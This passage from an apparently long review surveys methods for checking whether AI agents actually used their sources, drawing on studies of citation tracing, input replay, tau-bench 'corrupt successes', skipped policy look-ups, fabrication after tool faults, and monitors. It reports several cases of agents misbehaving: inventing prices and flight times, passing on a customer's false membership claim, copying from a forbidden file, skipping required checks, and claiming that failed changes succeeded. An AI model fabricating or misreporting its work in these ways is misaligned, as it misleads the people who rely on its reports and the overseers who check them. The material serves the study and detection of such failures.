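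In longer sessions, accuracy fell to between 55% and 63%. All these figures come from ten Chinese question-and-answer cases whose labels a language model helped to produce, so they are a rough guide at best. The method is promising for finding which passage to read first after something has gone wrong, but it is too inaccurate to be the only basis for rejecting an output.

Hou and colleagues start by asking which input sentences caused which output sentences. Similar wording isn't enough to establish this, because it shows only a possible source. SPIDER's reconstructions of database transfers have the same limitation.

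### Evidence before a row enters the table

A check can also take place while the agent is still working. *Stage–Audit* (Shen, 2026) gives the example of a table of long rivers that cross national borders, which an agent must assemble from many Wikipedia pages. One model, the curator, proposes rows. A row can enter the table only if it carries a web address and a location on the page, such as a section or an information box. The curator may use its memory to decide where to look but not to justify a row.

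A second model, the auditor, can add findings but cannot change the table. Megagon Labs' article *Stage-Audit* explains that an agent that silently repaired its own table would leave no trace of its errors. The auditor has 12 checks, some of which apply to the whole table. In the river example, it finds two problems that a citation for each row would not have revealed: the table has 31 rows instead of 33, and the Ural belongs to both Europe and Asia.

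Shen compared this procedure with a single request to the same model on 51 tables. With the procedure, 50.5% of the pages the model named were relevant, compared with 35.6% for the single request. The rows became slightly worse. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes missing and superfluous rows, the procedure reached 0.534, a single request 0.588, and a model working from memory 0.619. The procedure apparently dropped some correct rows that the model produced from memory because they had no acceptable location. On eight of the 51 tables, the auditor accepted no rows at all. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on whether the user needs a table that someone can check. With a different model, Llama 3.3, the procedure made almost no difference.

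Requiring a location is also a weaker check than opening it. Shen writes that further rounds of repair would need either external retrieval or an auditor that names replacement pages, and leaves both to future work. This suggests the models in the experiment did not look up the pages again. If so, a curator could also have supplied a plausible location from memory.

### Citations added after the fact

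Stage-Audit mainly targets rows that the model recalls from memory and then supports with a plausible citation. Opening the cited page often exposes the problem, because the page does not contain the fact. Rasheed and colleagues cite DeepTRACE, an evaluation of research agents in which 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. They attribute inaccurate citations partly to retrieval by similarity. A search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom also returns papers that found it does not, because they mention the same treatment and symptom.

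A late citation that happens to be correct is a harder case. The page supports the row, so a reader can use it to confirm the fact, but the citation misrepresents how the agent worked. If the page had given a different figure, the agent might have written the same row and looked for another page to cite. A correct late citation is therefore weak evidence about the next row, which may have no supporting page.

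Checks of whether a source supports a claim cannot detect this, because the source does support it. DeepTRACE would count such citations as accurate, and Shen identifies the hazard but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The order of events in the run record sometimes helps. If the agent wrote a row before it opened the cited page, the row cannot have come from that reading of the page. The reverse order proves little because, as Wang and colleagues warn, one step can follow another without depending on it.

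### Changing an input

The most general way to test whether an agent used a source is to replay the run with that source changed or removed and see whether the output changes accordingly. Replacing the medical agents' search results with irrelevant text was a test of this kind.

To clean their training data, Yu and colleagues masked each piece of cited evidence in turn, left the rest of the run unchanged, and re-evaluated the answer and its provenance. If neither changed, they discarded the record. After this and the other filters, 14,183 of 23,655 candidates remained.

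If two tool results contain the same fact, as with BayTours and its two boat tours, removing one may not change the agent's answer, even if the agent relied on it. The answer may also change when the agent didn't rely on the removed result, because an agent's output varies between identical runs.

Changing a value to something distinctive avoids much of this uncertainty. If the file reader returns $64.37 for the fourth receipt instead of $63.10, and the agent then enters $64.37, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The rest of the material has to stay consistent with the new value, though. An agent that can also see the card total might notice a $1.27 difference and question the amount, so the experimenter should also raise the total from $160.75 to $162.02.

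The evidence still concerns the replay, not the original run. The agent may have remembered an amount in the original run but read it in the replay. This is unlikely if several replays agree, but each replay takes as long and costs as much as the part of the run it repeats. Runs that send emails or pay invoices, for instance, can't be replayed safely unless the developer replaces the real tools with simulated ones.

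### The receipts again

The table shows what three of these methods would return for the employee's spreadsheets.

| Check | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the amounts against all tool results | 5 of 5 found | 5 of 5 found | 3 of 5 found |
| Match the amounts against the scans only | 5 of 5 found | 3 of 5 found | 3 of 5 found |
| Recompute the total from the spreadsheet's entries | $160.75, passes | $160.75, passes | $160.75, passes |
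| Recompute the total from the scans | $160.75, passes | $70.15, fails | $70.15, fails |
| Change receipt 4 in the scan result and replay | Entry follows | No amount to change | No amount to change |
| Change the fourth amount in the forbidden file and replay | No effect | Entry follows | No effect |

The first two rows differ only in where the program searches. A check that accepts a match in any tool result passes run B, because the forbidden file's contents also appear in a tool result.

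Recomputing the total has a similar problem if the program adds up the spreadsheet's own entries, because that tests only the agent's arithmetic, which was correct in all three runs. To test the derivation, the program has to start from the amounts that the file reader returned.

Changing the forbidden file confirms that run B's entry depended on it. For run C, a replay can show whether the agent fitted its invented amounts to the card total or matched it by luck, which couldn't be determined from the spreadsheet and its total. If the agent had seen the card statement, the experimenter can raise the total on it to $162.02. If the two invented amounts then add up to $91.87 instead of $90.60 in repeated replays, the agent is fitting them to the total.

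### Cost, coverage and cooperation

| Method | Cost | What it covers | What the agent must do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Negligible | Copied values and quotations | Nothing | Availability, and support for literal copies |
| Recomputation | Low, once someone has written the calculation | Totals, averages and similar values | Nothing, if the calculation is clear | Support |
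| Pointers filled in by code | Building the system, then negligible | Values and quotations with a fixed location | Supply pointers, or the cell stays empty | Use of the source for the copied value |
| Provenance written by the model | Training and a model to judge records | Any sentence | Report its sources honestly | Support and availability |
| Tracing back through steps | $0.06 to $2.12 per claim in VeriTrail's tests | Claims in long, multi-stage texts | Nothing, if software saves every stage | Support and availability |
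| Text similarity | Seconds of computing per answer | Any sentence, with many errors | Nothing | A probable source |
| Evidence before entry | A second model, and some lost rows | Rows of a table | Supply a location for each row | Support, if someone opens the location |
| Changing an input | At least one replay per input | Any run that can be replayed | Nothing | Use, in the replay |

Methods that depend on the agent's cooperation differ in how visibly they fail without it. If an agent withholds a pointer, anyone can see the empty cell, but a false provenance record looks like a true one until a verifier examines it. Pointers are therefore the better choice for spreadsheets and forms, where most values come from a definite place. Reports and summaries need one of the methods for judging support, which have higher costs and error rates.

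Using the methods in sequence also saves effort. An employee can compare five receipts by hand, but a company with five thousand could match every amount against the scans and have a person look only at those without a match. It could then replay a small sample of runs to learn whether its agent reads the receipts or only cites them.

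## Failures that pass an output check and fail a derivation check

Derivation checks need a run record and often a second model, so they are worth running only if they catch failures that output checks miss. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often such failures occur in simulated customer service. They regraded runs that a well-known benchmark had scored as successful, this time on what the agent said and did along the way. They call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct end state but the agent breaks a rule or misreports what it did or found.

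### Four integrity tests

The τ-bench benchmark gives an agent a written company policy, tools that read and change a database, and a customer played by another language model. In the airline tasks the agent books, changes and cancels flights, and in the retail tasks it handles orders and returns. The score depends mainly on whether the final database matches the expected one.

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It read the policy, the expected result and the full transcript, and applied four integrity tests:

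| Test | What has to agree | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the policy | The agent changes a flight's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the policy and its text | The agent describes a 48-hour free cancellation period that does not exist |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it does and the logged tool calls | The customer approves a cancellation, but the agent never makes the call |
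| Data faithfulness | The data the agent reports and the tools' results | The agent invents a flight number and a price |

A run scores 1 on a test if it contains no violation and 0 otherwise. Two more tests cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. If *U* is 1 for a run that the benchmark counts as a success, the stricter score is

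*U*′ = *U* · *I*<sub>pc</sub> · *I*<sub>pf</sub> · *I*<sub>ec</sub> · *I*<sub>df</sub> · *I*<sub>intent</sub> · *I*<sub>qf</sub>.

The first four factors after *U* are the integrity tests, listed in the same order as in the table. Every factor is 0 or 1, so a single violation cancels the success.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate with all six tests | Share of successes that were corrupt |
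|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark's own measure but much lower on the stricter one, so a company choosing between them by success rate would have picked the model with more violations. Consistency was also much lower on the stricter measure. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation. The other two models completed 3% and 4% in all four without a violation.

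### The 131 airline cases

Because these figures depend on a model's judgments, Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge marked as corrupt successes. They confirmed 124, so the judge's precision was 94% to 95% for each model. The case counts imply about 200 airline runs per model, so removing the false alarms would lower the corrupt share of airline successes only slightly, from 27% to 25% for GPT-5 and from 78% to about 75% for Mistral.

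The review covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. That matters most for GPT-5, which was judging its own transcripts. People also disagree more about process than about results. Rosset and colleagues' automatic verifier agreed less with human labels on process than on outcome in all three of their settings.

Some of the confirmed cases could have caused harm. In one, a customer with a delayed flight falsely told GPT-5 that she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. The run earned full marks because GPT-5 had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The colleague would probably have trusted the note and given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

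In another case, Kimi moved a customer to the correct flight but told him that the second leg left at 5:00 PM, although the tool had returned 23:00.

Mistral had not looked up a price for the new cabin when it told a third customer that an upgrade would cost $69. The customer agreed to pay $69, and the system charged $209. Cao and colleagues also count the agent's figure for the original fare, $131, as fabricated, because the booking showed a payment of $161. That is doubtful, because the new fare was $340 and $340 − $131 = $209, so the system itself seems to have used $131 as the original fare. The run is a corrupt success either way, because the agent invented the $69 price.

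The review also exposed flaws in the benchmark. In one run, a simulated customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change it or add insurance, then offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted but included the end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so the agent had no turn to make the booking. The run earned full marks because the database had not changed. If the booking had gone through, the score would have been 0, even though the policy allows new bookings and the task's written requirements concerned only the original ticket.

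Others have found problems with the same tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks in which an ambiguous policy leaves no uniquely correct action. A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including these seven. For the seven, it edited the customers' instructions or the expected actions but left the ambiguous policy text alone. The ambiguity also affects the integrity tests, since a judge can't reliably decide whether an agent complied with a rule that has two reasonable readings.

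The most serious objection to the headline range of 27% to 78% is that every violation counts equally. Kimi committed one violation by saying that basic economy tickets can't be modified without mentioning that the customer could upgrade the cabin. Under the formula, that omission cancels a success just as charging a customer three times the agreed amount does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by operational risk. Without such weights, their figures measure how often an agent did something wrong on the way to a correct end state, but not how often it did something a company would refuse to accept.

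### Derivation failures and other broken rules

Not all of these violations are failures of derivation. Changing a destination against the policy would be wrong whatever the agent had read beforehand. The reviewed airline cases contained the following errors, with some runs containing several:

| Test failed | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | 2 | 8 | 27 |
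| Policy faithfulness | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Execution consistency | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Policy compliance | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| Customer's wishes and questions | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Data faithfulness errors are the clearest case, because the agent attributes a value to a tool that returned something else or nothing. Policy faithfulness errors are similar, in that the agent states a rule, such as a cancellation period, that isn't in the policy document it should come from. Together, the two categories account for 35% of GPT-5's errors, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's.

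Most of the execution errors were failures to act, such as a transfer that the customer had approved and the agent never made. The simulator caused four of Mistral's 14. Policy compliance failures include both plain breaches of the rules and skipped checks, where the agent made a decision without the information it should have used. Skipped checks are derivation failures, but the published counts don't separate them from plain breaches.

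A combined count of rule violations can be misleading. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) extracted rules from the agent's instructions and had a model check each run against them. Of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. This is not necessarily worse than Mistral's result, because by far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which need not affect the outcome. It accounted for 449 of the 723 violations across all the Claude runs.

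The same study also checked grounding, meaning whether the values that agents passed to their tools came from the conversation so far. All three models scored between 98 and 99 out of 100, so the agents rarely made up a tool's inputs, even though they often broke rules. However, Sharma and colleagues found 11 cases in which Claude added up fares itself when it should have called the calculator.

Many of the corrupt successes also passed only one particular output check, the benchmark's database comparison. The agent's messages are output too, and comparing the 5:00 PM departure with the flight schedule would have revealed the error without a run record. A company could therefore catch some of these failures by checking more of the output, but not skipped checks that leave both the database and the messages correct.

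### Required checks that agents skipped

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies only skipped checks. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and says he made it this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. An agent that cancels without looking up the booking date still reaches the correct end state if the customer is telling the truth.

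Their method detects these cases in four steps:

1. Before the test, a model turns the written policy into small programs, one for each tool that changes data. Each program looks up the facts that the policy requires and decides whether the change is allowed.
2. After a run, the method finds every tool call that changed data and executes the matching program.
3. Whenever the program needs a fact, the method searches the agent's earlier tool results for it. Any tool that returns the same fact is acceptable, but the customer's word is not.
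4. If the agent never retrieved the fact and the end state is nevertheless correct, the run is a near-miss.

Six models attempted each of 50 corrected airline tasks four times. Between 8% and 17% of the runs that changed data were near-misses, depending on the model. The rate was 17.3% for GPT5-chat, 14.4% for Kimi-K2.5, 14.0% for Gemini-3-pro and 8.6% for GPT-oss-120b. Models with more visible policy violations did not clearly have more near-misses, so the number of visible violations is a poor predictor of the number of hidden ones.

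The detector's reliability depends on which model wrote its search code. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near-miss, but more than half of its alarms were false. Rabinovich and colleagues used the Claude Sonnet 4 code for their results.

Later studies of newer models found higher rates, though they count individual data changes rather than runs. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), three agents skipped a required look-up before 14.7% to 33.8% of their data changes. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), an ordinary agent did so before 25.4% of its data changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks, even in runs with a correct result.

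In *PolicyGuard*, the rate of skipped look-ups rose for all three agents, to between 22.2% and 38.5%, when the policy programs blocked bad calls during a run. This is probably because agents responded to a blocked call by changing its arguments and retrying, without looking up what they had missed. A separate model that checked each proposed change against the conversation and the policy lowered the rate for every agent.

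*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), from Salesforce, is the closest thing to a regrading of late-2026 models. It tested sixteen systems, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 555 customer-management tasks. Like the formula above, its score requires a run to pass every applicable check. These checks can cover the agent's actions, their arguments and order, its reply, the final state and forbidden steps. Of the 6,432 runs whose tasks included a check of the reply, 650 (about 10%) passed that check but failed as a whole.

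However, the 650 include runs with a wrong end state, which an ordinary output check would also catch. In one of the benchmark's examples, an agent charged a customer's $15.50 purchase twice. The reply, the actions and their order all passed, and only the final state revealed the mistake, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The study also found that on tasks with explicit prohibitions, 91.2% of runs respected all of them but only 66.8% passed every check, so most of the failures were incomplete or incorrect work. These studies all use different tests, so they don't show whether corrupt success has become rarer since GPT-5.

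### What one correct entry shows

Arithmetic shows how much an output check can reveal about derivation. Suppose an agent fills in 1,000 entries, inventing 10% of them and reading the rest from their sources. The entries it reads are right 98% of the time. If the field is a dollar amount, suppose invented values are right 5% of the time. If it is a yes-or-no field, such as whether a receipt is in dollars, an agent that always answers yes might be right 90% of the time.

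| | Dollar amount | Yes-or-no field |
|---|---|---|
| Read and right | 882 | 882 |
| Read and wrong | 18 | 18 |
| Invented and right | 5 | 90 |
| Invented and wrong | 95 | 10 |
| Chance that a correct entry was invented | 5/887 = 0.6% | 90/972 = 9.3% |
| Chance that a wrong entry was invented | 95/113 = 84% | 10/28 = 36% |

Before anyone checks an entry, the chance that the agent invented it is 10%. Finding that a dollar amount is correct lowers that chance to about 0.6%, which is low enough for most purposes. Finding that a yes-or-no entry is correct lowers it only to 9.3%, so the check provides almost no evidence about where the entry came from. A wrong yes-or-no entry is also harder to interpret, since it is more likely to be a misreading than an invention.

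In general, if *q* is the share of invented entries, *g* the chance that an invented entry is right and *r* the chance that an entry the agent read is right, then

P(invented | correct) = *qg* / (*qg* + (1 − *q*)*r*).

A correct entry multiplies the odds that the agent invented it by *g*/*r*. This factor is 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05, for the dollar amount and 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, for the yes-or-no field. If the agent either read a whole form or invented all of it, and its guesses for different fields are independent, it would take 35 correct yes-or-no answers to provide as much evidence as one correct dollar amount.

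Agents can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly without deriving the answer. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) examines agents that must run a chemistry simulation and then choose among four values. When Claude and GPT agents answered numerical questions correctly, the right value had appeared in 69% to 95% of the runs. In most of the other runs, none of the four values had appeared, and the agent had picked the nearest one. A grader that checked only the chosen option would have given these answers full credit.

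### What a spot check misses

The example of the table of 1,000 entries holds only if someone checks the entry in question, and people usually check only a sample of a large table. If 5% of the entries are invented and a reviewer checks 20 at random, the chance that the sample contains no invented entries is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, about 36%. If half of the invented values happen to be right, only 2.5% of the entries will fail the check, and the chance of finding no errors rises to 0.975<sup>20</sup>, about 60%.

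| Share of entries invented | Share of inventions that are right | Chance that 20 checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 36% | 59 |
| 5% | 50% | 60% | 119 |
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 598 |
| 0.6% | 0% | 89% | 498 |

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, reviewers examined 800 real conversations for each of two versions of a customer-support agent. They found unsupported claims in 5.0% of answers from the version trained to imitate good examples, and in 0.6% after further training that rewarded supported claims. The lower rate makes the remaining cases much harder to find by sampling.

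If 20 random checks find nothing wrong, up to 14% of all entries could still fail, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a company with 5,000 receipts, that would be up to 700 wrong amounts.

Random sampling is also inefficient if invented amounts cluster, as they do in run C, where the agent invented amounts only after a failed read. Suppose 250 of the company's 5,000 entries are invented, and all 250 are among the 300 that followed a failed read. An entry picked at random from the full set has a 5% chance of being invented, but one picked from those 300 has an 83% chance. The reviewer still compares amounts with receipts, but needs the run record to know which entries followed a failed read.

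### When nobody knows the answer

Easy guesses and rare inventions weaken an output check even when someone can look up every answer, which is often impossible. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), from NashNova Research, contains 230 financial questions from real requests, none with a reference answer. Graders can score answers against criteria for a good analysis, but an analysis can meet the criteria and still contain false figures. When the benchmark also penalised factual errors, the leading system lost 7.58 points out of 100 and fell to fourth place.

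To find those errors, the benchmark splits each answer into separate claims and checks each claim twice. The first check is for support in the run record, where the agent's own reasoning doesn't count as evidence. The second is for truth, using outside sources if necessary. Depending on the system, between 43% and 91% of the claims without support in the record were true. Many were presumably facts the model had learned in training.

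This range shows how easily an unsupported claim can pass a fact check. If we use it in place of the 5% chance of a correct guess in the earlier calculation and keep the other assumptions, a claim that passes still has a 5% to 9% chance of having no support. A reviewer who relied only on the run record and rejected every unsupported claim as false would be wrong about nearly half of them for one system and about nine in ten for another.

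A question may also have an answer that changes too often for a fixed answer key. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) had agents answer questions from live websites, where prices and availability can change from day to day. In one example, an agent had to find out what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It reached a search page with loosely related results, such as one on "Diabetes Burnout", and reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. No page it had seen supported this, but the answer was plausible, and a grader without the screenshots could easily have accepted it.

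Nam and colleagues therefore multiply task success by two further factors, as in the customer-service study. One is whether the agent saw the evidence that a reliable answer requires, and the other is whether that evidence supports the agent's main claims. People wrote the evidence requirements for each of the 220 tasks in advance. When two annotators independently wrote requirements for 50 tasks, they agreed on 48. So a derivation check can have an agreed standard even when the answer has none. The judge's verdicts matched people's in 58% to 72% of cases when it worked directly from the screenshots, and in 89% to 97% when it first listed the evidence visible in them.

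### When a forbidden source is accurate

Output checks are weakest against an illegitimate source that supplies true values. Suppose the agent copies 10% of its entries from a forbidden file, as in run B, and the file is always right (*g* = 1). The chance that a correct entry came from the file is then 100/982, or about 10.2%. A correct entry is slightly more likely to have been copied than an entry chosen at random, because the file is more accurate than the agent's own reading.

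An agent can produce the right output by relying on a customer's unverified claim. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that gives Gold members a discount. If a customer mentions being a Gold member and supplies a customer number, almost every model they tried calculates the price without looking up the membership. The prices are right and pass every output check as long as customers are honest, but a customer who lies about being a member also gets the discount.

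## Failures that pass a derivation check

A derivation check misses other kinds of error besides the $21.50 entry for the smudged receipt. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents give wrong answers after a tool fails, and built a check to prevent those answers. The check helped least when a tool returned only part of the data, which was the fault that produced the most wrong answers.

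### Thirty tasks with faulty tools

Each of the 30 tasks needed a minimum of two to seven tool calls. Agents worked with real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. In each faulted run, one chosen tool call was set to fail, but every task had another route to the answer. The nine kinds of fault included timeouts, refused permissions, missing files and locked databases. In the fault called partial success, the tool returned truncated data without an error.

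Four agents completed 525 faulted runs each, 2,100 in total. A separate model compared every final answer with the known correct answer. It classed answers as fabricated if they asserted wrong or unsupported values, and as honest failures if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
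| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model with a high success rate can still fabricate when it fails.

The kind of fault mattered more than the agent. With truncated data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, compared with 6.1% to 16.4% for the other eight faults. The 38.3% probably understates the problem, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the truncation changed nothing, for instance when the tool had only one row to return. When the operating system refused permission, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure.

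In one run, an agent had to add up the revenue in a set of records. The tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues attribute such answers to silent ingestion. When a call visibly failed, agents that repeated it three or more times fabricated answers less often (7.0% of runs) than those that repeated it once or not at all (20.7%). When the tool returned truncated or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether asking again would have helped, and in this setup the tool would have returned damaged data again.

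These comparisons do not establish a cause, because the agents chose when to retry. Another experiment kept the task and the failing call the same and varied only the content the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

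Agents that received a refusal honestly reported failure about as often as those that received partial data, but they more often found the other route and got the right answer, presumably because the refusal showed that they needed one. The effect varied a lot between models. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a refusal, but the smaller Llama model's fell only from 37% to 33%.

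Instructing agents to report unavailable data rather than fabricate it lowered the fabrication rate across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with truncated data the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't know rows are missing can't report them. Written reasoning helped somewhat, since removing it raised the rate for truncated data to 52%.

### A four-stage answer check

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a stronger model that watches the run and can advise the agent once an error has appeared. Before it accepts a final answer, the monitor applies up to four stages:

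1. *Grounding*: code extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool result.
2. *Restating*: if the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
3. *Recomputing*: for a sum, average or count, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the result differs. This happens before any objection from the grounding stage, so that correct totals pass.
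4. *Drift*: a model checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one in the task.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection, so a mistaken objection doesn't necessarily lose a correct answer. This matters because an early version of the check, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, was often wrong. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones.

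The grounding stage is lenient and would pass run C's spreadsheet, because three of the five amounts appear in the scans. If the task had asked for the total, recomputing it would have caught the problem, since the amounts the agent retrieved add up to $70.15.

| | No monitor | Without the drift stage | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all faults | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated, all faults | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
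| Fabricated, truncated data | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The overall improvement is substantial, although some of it may come from the stronger model's advice rather than from the check. With truncated data, the full monitor's improvement was small, from 38.3% to 40.7%, or eight runs out of 324, and is probably due to chance. The version whose answer check used only code did not help at all on truncated data.

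One reason is that the monitor starts only after a visible error, and truncated data doesn't cause one. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the full monitor never acted. But running it every time would not have been enough. The agent used the right source and correctly summed the rows that the tool returned, so any check that starts from those rows will also get $32,000.

### Whether this is fabrication

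Kaynar and colleagues assign the label "fabricated" by comparing the answer with the known correct one, which is an output check. An agent that makes up $32,000 therefore gets the same label as one that correctly adds up only half of the rows.

The second agent did not fabricate the number, if fabrication means claiming that a value came from a source when it did not. The unsupported part of its answer is "across all rows". If nothing in the tool's output suggested that rows were missing, this was an honest error. If the agent had already seen that the file was twice as long, it was at best careless. The three-way grading does not separate these two cases.

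Counting both cases under the broader label makes sense when measuring harm, because a manager who budgets on the basis of $32,000 is misled equally in either case. It makes less sense when choosing a remedy, because a search for invented numbers will never find this one.

The same problem arises in research papers that AI agents write. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had people trace 256 numbers from such papers to the agents' own files. Of the 53 results that lacked support, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper, for example, reported a standard deviation as a method's error. The other six had no source in the files, though the agent may have calculated some of them without saving them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call the larger group misattribution and argue that it needs a different remedy from invention. Silent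 ingestion also needs a different remedy from invention, so it seems better to keep "fabrication" for values that did not come from the source.

### Checking that nothing is missing

A check can catch a truncated total only if it is given the amount of data there should have been. Suppose the file reader lists only three of the five scans and returns no error. The agent enters $18.40, $42.00 and $9.75 and reports $70.15 as the cost of the trip. Every entry has a legitimate source. But the employee knows she had five receipts, and the card statement shows $160.75, so either a count of the receipts or an output check against the statement would reveal the gap.

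Software can make the same comparison if the tool reports both how many records matched and how many it returned. If the tool reports only the second number, a separate query can count the matches. Records can also disappear after the tool returns them. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, therefore recommends comparing the tool's own output, the version the surrounding software passes on, and the agent's answer.

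*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes such a failure in a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 returned the message "Found 20 document(s)", but 4,772 documents matched, and 20 was the most the tool could return. The agent could not tell from the message that there were more matches.

Jeffries wrote ten answers with false totals, such as that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, and showed each to three verifier models along with the tool's message. All three models accepted every answer when the message didn't state how many matches the tool had left out, and rejected every answer when it did. The new messages also reduced the share of agents' answers that gave false totals from 62% to zero. These messages included instructions as well as the missing facts, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The models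 included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much newer than most of those in the fault study, but even a better model can't read a number that is missing from its input.

The wording of the verifier's task also mattered. Jeffries gave verifiers 46 false answers that agents had written after misleading messages. Verifiers accepted 96% of them when asked whether the tool's output supported the answer. They still accepted 61% when also given the missing facts, arguably with good reason, since the tool's output did support the answers. They rejected every answer only when they had the facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. Better evidence may therefore not be enough if a derivation check's instructions limit it to judging support.

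Claims that something is absent are especially vulnerable because they depend on the whole source, as missing answers in a database do. The archive's assistant also had a tool that searched within a document. When a search found nothing, the tool reported that it had covered the full text, even though it stopped after 1,000,000 characters. In seven documents, some words appeared only after that point.

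*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a partial remedy. The software that runs the tools signs a record of every call, including the number of results, with a key that the agent doesn't have. If an agent reports that it found no emails when the tool returned three, the signed record contradicts it. The method caught 91.3% of such false reports in a set of simulated responses. But the record counts only what the tool returned, so if a tool returned 20 documents and missed another 4,752, the signed record would still be genuine.

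### Wrong sources and misread sources

A source can be legitimate and complete but wrong. If a restaurant charges $63.10 for a $36.10 meal and prints the wrong amount on the receipt, an agent that enters $63.10 has done exactly what the employee asked. The usual remedy is to check a second source. Here the menu would reveal the error, but the card statement would not, because it shows the same wrong charge.

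He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, set out conditions that evidence must meet to refute a tool's report:

- Its source has at least as much authority on the fact in question.
- It concerns the same item.
- It concerns the same request or state of affairs.
- The original fault has not affected it.
- Together with what the agent already knows, it is enough to contradict the report.

In one test, an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a flight but stored nothing. Looking up the reservation again would have revealed this. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They had seen the unchanged reservation before first using the report in only 17 of those 101 runs, and in 57 they never saw it. In 14 of the 17, the agent still maintained at the end that the change had gone through. It would be safer for software to look up the record after every change and block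 a report of success if the record doesn't match it.

Checking a result again helps only if the check can reach correct data. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, left data tables intact but altered what the tools returned from them. In their main example, a tool attached the highest revenue, $450,000, to the wrong store. Across 118 tasks, such changes lowered three agents' success rates by 26 to 39 percentage points. A second attempt helped when only the first result was false. When later results could also be false, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer.

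Calculations are easier to check because the agent can redo them without the tool. In an example from *When Tools Lie* (2026), a faulty tool gave −9/2 as the value of 3*x*² − 9*x* − 5 at *x* = 3. After a separate verifier rejected this answer, the agent calculated the value itself as 27 − 27 − 5 = −5.

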